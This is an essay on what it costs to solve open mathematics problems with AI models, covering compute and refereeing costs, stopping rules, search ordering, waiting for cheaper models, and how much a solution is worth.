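For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues estimate "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000 per result. If OpenAI spent the same amount on each of the 4,000 problems, the campaign cost $400,000 to $4 million. Including the failed attempts, that is $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true average may be higher, since a failed attempt often continues until it reaches its limit. The estimate also excludes the extra computing for the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function, which they think took far more than the usual three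 hours.

Binder estimated how many arithmetic operations the models performed and then priced the computing. Finding a solution cost $110 on average for nine problems with usable data, and writing a proof in Lean cost $940 on average across 49 problems. Both averages cover successes only. His conversion is about $4 per 10^18 operations, which puts the nine solutions at about $7 to $330 each and the Lean proofs at about $10 to $8,000. He calls the estimates highly uncertain because laboratories publish little of the necessary data.

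| Search | Successful run | Average with failures | One more solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | $200 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's 68 conjectures | $218 and $247 | About $10,000 | Over $90,000 |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | $100 to $1,000 | $1,100 to $11,000, if failures cost the same | Unknown |
| Binder's nine problems | $110 | Unknown | Unknown |

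### Why estimates for Navier–Stokes differ so much

Estimates for the Navier–Stokes proof run from $2.7 million to more than $40 million. Binder got the lowest figure by pricing 6.5 × 10^23 operations at the same $4 per 10^18. It leaves out the cost of training the model, because laboratories build models mainly for coding and other paid work.

A customer would have paid more. At GPT-6 Astra's retail price of $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion that OpenAI reported for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Willison's $15 million is closer to an average cost because it covers the output tokens from every problem in the effort, including the other Millennium problems, which the agents did not solve.

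The highest figure, $40 million, appears in the headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026), without a calculation to support it. Input tokens could explain it, because an agent rereads its notes and messages at each step, and customers pay for that reading as well as for the writing. Astra's input costs $10 per million tokens, or $1 for text the system has recently processed and stored. At the lower price, the $33.5 million left after paying for output would cover about 260 tokens of reading for every token written. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens to write a few hundred would reach that ratio, so a bill of $40 million is quite possible.

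OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. That fits the lower estimates better, but it is not clear what the executives included. The cost to OpenAI depends on what else the machines could have been doing. If they would have stood idle, the effort cost little more than electricity. If OpenAI turned away paying customers to make room for it, the effort cost what those customers would have paid, which could be close to the retail price.

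### Checking and writing up

These figures leave out the cost of refereeing. Referees spent a day and a half on each submission in First Proof's second round. If a day of an expert's time costs $1,000, that comes to $1,500 per submission, compared with about $230 for the computing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submissions cost about $12 each to produce, so at that rate refereeing one cost more than a hundred times as much as producing it.

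Lean can replace part of that reading. This wasn't realistic until recently because producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. At Binder's average of $940, a Lean proof now costs less than the referees' day and a half, although that average includes only proofs that somebody managed to formalise.

Let c be the cost of an attempt, v the average cost of checking what it produces, and w the cost of preparing a correct solution for publication. The full cost per solution is then

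(c + v)/p + w.

Suppose that an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 3% of the time, and that one attempt in ten produces a proof plausible enough for a referee to read. If v, the checking cost per attempt, is then $150, the search costs $15,000 per solution. If a mathematician also spends a week, at a cost of $5,000, preparing each correct proof, and a Lean version costs $940, the full cost is about $21,000, more than twice the $10,000 for computing alone.

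The cost of each attempt includes v because referees read failures as well as successes, but a searcher pays w only after a success. A cheaper model therefore reduces the full cost by a much smaller percentage than it reduces the computing cost. If the computing in this example became free, a solution would still cost about $11,000.

### When to stop

Another attempt is worth buying if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a solution, is greater than the cost of the attempt and its checking. With V for the value of a solution after paying for the write-up, the condition is

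pV > c + v.

The p in this rule is the chance for the next attempt, which falls with each failure. To work out by how much, a searcher needs a starting belief about the success rates of similar problems. A beta distribution with parameters a and b gives the first attempt a success rate of a/(a + b). After n failures, Meir and colleagues show that this becomes

a/(a + b + n).

With a = 0.1 and b = 1.9, most problems on the list are nearly hopeless and a few are fairly easy. The first attempt has a 5% chance of success. After ten failures, the chance is 0.1/12, or 0.83%. At $300 an attempt, the cost per expected solution rises from $6,000 to $36,000, with each failure adding $3,000.

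The table gives the largest number of attempts worth making at one problem under this belief.

| Value of a solution | Attempts at $300, free checking | Chance of solving it | Attempts if checking adds $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 8% | 1 |
| $20,000 | 5 | 14% | 3 |
| $50,000 | 15 | 21% | 10 |
| $100,000 | 32 | 27% | 21 |

A solution worth ten times as much justifies 16 times as many attempts, but the chance of finding it only about triples. Past spending should not affect whether to make another attempt. A searcher who has spent $9,600 on 32 failures should stop even if the solution is worth $100,000, because the next attempt costs $300 and has less than a 0.3% chance of success.

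A buyer needs to look only one attempt ahead here, because the chance of success falls with each attempt. If the next attempt is not worth buying, no later one will be. That would change if earlier work produced something that helped later attempts, as OpenAI's Euler solution seems to have done for Navier–Stokes.

The starting belief matters a lot, and for open problems it is largely guesswork. If every problem had the same 5% chance on every attempt, ten failures would not change the odds of the next attempt, and a solution would still cost $6,000. A searcher with a long list can learn whether the chances differ between problems by trying every unsolved problem once per round and recording the results. Under a beta distribution, the number of attempts per new solution grows by 1/a each round. With a = 0.1, it goes from 20 in the first round to 30 in the second and 40 in the third. Meir and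 colleagues used this relationship to estimate the power-law exponent for a small Llama model on programming problems. The first 15 rounds gave 0.34, the same as direct measurement with many more attempts. But a campaign that solves only two or three problems a round would give a very noisy estimate.

### Which problem to try next

The economist Martin Weitzman, who later described growth as a recombination of ideas, solved a related problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an uncertain reward, and the searcher can keep only the best reward found. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and opening the box. If opening costs c and the reward is X, z solves

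c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward found so far is greater than the z of every unopened box. If a box costs c to open and contains V with probability p and otherwise nothing, z is V − c/p, the value of a solution minus its expected cost.

Suppose that a laboratory wants one result to present at a conference. Solving a routine problem would be worth $10,000, and a $1,000 attempt has a 50% chance of success. Solving a famous problem would be worth $100,000, and a $2,000 attempt has a 5% chance. On its own, the routine problem has the higher expected profit, at $4,000 against $3,000, but the famous problem has the higher z, at $60,000 against $8,000. The laboratory does better by trying the famous problem first, because it can still fall back on the routine one if that attempt fails. It earns $6,800 on average in this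 order, compared with $5,500 if it starts with the routine problem and stops if that works.

If several methods would all solve the same problem, V is the same for each, and the rule reduces to trying the one with the lowest c/p first. A cheap model may not have the lowest c/p if its success rate is too low. At $30 an attempt and a 0.1% success rate, a solution costs $30,000 on average, three times as much as with a model that costs $300 an attempt and succeeds 3% of the time.

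Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything about it. A failed attempt reveals much less, since the problem may still be solvable, so the searcher has to lower that problem's p and compare it with the others again. In most campaigns, the searcher also keeps every solution, not only the best. So if all the problems are equally valuable and look equally hard at the start, the searcher should always try the unsolved problem with the fewest failures next.

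Under the policy that Meir and colleagues call Reset-and-Discard, a model tries each unsolved problem once before going round again. They compared this with staying on each problem until it is solved, mostly by replaying stored results in random order. On grade-school word problems, a small Llama model solved 81% of the set in the first round, compared with 34% when it stayed on each problem and used the same total number of attempts.

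The savings were larger on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub bugs for coding agents to fix. Reset-and-Discard reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and cost 18 to 38 times less. Meir and colleagues also proved that the advantage holds with an imperfect verifier, as long as the rates at which it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones add up to less than 100%.

Few people would stay on a hopeless problem indefinitely, so a sensible searcher would save less than this. Under the beta distribution above, with an endless supply of fresh problems, making one attempt at each costs an average of $6,000 per solution. Allowing up to five attempts before moving on costs about $10,200, and never moving on has no finite average cost. Most of the benefit comes from having some limit, though a limit of one attempt still saves about 40% compared with a limit of five.

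When solutions differ in value, a searcher with a limited budget should rank problems by pV/(c + v), the expected value per dollar. A famous problem can therefore stay high in the ranking after many more failed attempts than an obscure one.

### When it pays to wait

A searcher can also wait for a better model. Suppose an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 1% of the time, and a model due in six months will succeed 10% of the time at the same price. A solution costs $30,000 on average now and will cost $3,000 then, so waiting saves $27,000. Waiting is the better choice if having the solution six months sooner is worth less than that.

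At a discount rate of 10% a year, a six-month delay reduces a solution's value by about 4.7%. Searching now is then worthwhile only if the solution is worth more than about $580,000, and few theorems are clearly worth that much.

Competition can change whether it is better to wait, as the rapid progress on Epoch AI's 68 conjectures suggests. If there is a 25% chance that somebody else solves a problem during the wait, and the searcher gets nothing for coming second, waiting reduces the solution's expected value by a quarter. Searching now is then better if the solution is worth more than about $108,000. A searcher who only wants to know the answer has an incentive to wait, because a rival may provide it for free.

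If the new model has only an even chance of raising p to 10%, and p otherwise stays at 1%, the expected saving from waiting falls to $13,500. New models also tend to cost more per token. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If p did rise to 10% but each attempt cost 2.5 times as much, a solution would cost $7,500 and waiting would save $22,500.

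Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of completing a task because models differ in how many tokens they need. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40% of the cost per task, and on its coding index at about 60%. The cost of a First Proof answer fell by more than two thirds over four months, but this comparison is rougher because the two rounds used different problems.

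Older models get cheaper too. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra cost about twice as much as Sol. Artificial Analysis later put the ratio at 2.5, which suggests that Sol's price had fallen by about a fifth.

These price declines may not last. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Shortages could keep retail prices high even if tokens become cheaper to produce. Waiting for a cheaper attempt would then be riskier than waiting for a model with a higher success rate.

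The largest searches have also grown faster than prices have fallen. A few days before OpenAI's August results, Anthropic reported a search for weaknesses in cryptography that used $100,000 of tokens, according to Willison. The Navier–Stokes effort followed five weeks later and, by Binder's estimates, used about 24,000 times as much computing as an average solution. If the cost of the same work fell by two thirds every four months, a search of that size would cost $110 after about three years, too late for laboratories that wanted the result in September 2026.

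A later result can also make an earlier one obsolete before anyone pays for it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 45 days after OpenAI's 7/8 theorem and made its bound obsolete, so anyone who wanted only the bound, and not the method, would have been better off waiting.

### What a solution is worth

A cash prize is the simplest measure of value. The $1 million for a Millennium Prize problem is less than the lowest estimate of what the Navier–Stokes effort cost, so the prize alone could not have justified the spending even if success had been certain. Erdős also offered money for many of his problems, with the amount depending on how important or difficult he thought each one was. But many of the 68 problems Adamczewski and Bloom included have no prize, and they left out some that have large prizes.

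OpenAI does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. It said its goal was to report on the progress of its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that after hearing rumours about Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Solving a famous problem may help a laboratory attract customers, investors and staff by showing what its models can do. That benefit depends on being early, which helps explain why OpenAI started work on the day it heard the rumours instead of waiting for a cheaper model.

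The value of a solution as a demonstration probably falls with each success. The first Millennium problem solved by AI was worldwide news, but the three hundredth result in a release gets little attention. Obscure problems have hardly any demonstration value unless many are solved together. If laboratories lose interest in showing what their models can do in mathematics, there will have to be another reason to pay for work on the remaining problems, even if that work has become cheaper.

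Solutions can also be valuable because people use them in later work, as they did with the unit distance disproof. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta result, but Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it. The result removes chance from some algorithms, but the random versions are already fast. Aaronson likewise does not expect the release's new method for the Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing tool, to be used in practice soon. The method lowers the number of steps from about n log n to n(log n)^0.9999999999999.

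Most open problems have no price because nobody can sell the solution. Anyone may use a theorem without paying, and the people who benefit may not appear for decades. Mathematicians receive credit instead, which leads to jobs and grants. But credit is a poor guide to value because it goes mainly to whoever solves a problem first and, as Bessis argued, little goes to the person who writes a readable proof.

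Aaronson quotes a statement about the October release from a group called the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He disagrees with the group, and compares its complaint to the number theorist G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. Still, without a buyer, the rule pV > c + v is hard to apply because the searcher has to guess V.

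One possible substitute is the cost of having a person do the work. Binder uses the effort behind one paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research, as a rough and probably optimistic estimate of how long a person would take to solve a problem. At an assumed $150,000 a year for salary and overheads, that is about $55,000. This is a reasonable value for a problem somebody would otherwise have worked on, but far too high if nobody would have. Under the beta distribution above, the cost per expected solution passes $55,000 after 17 failures.
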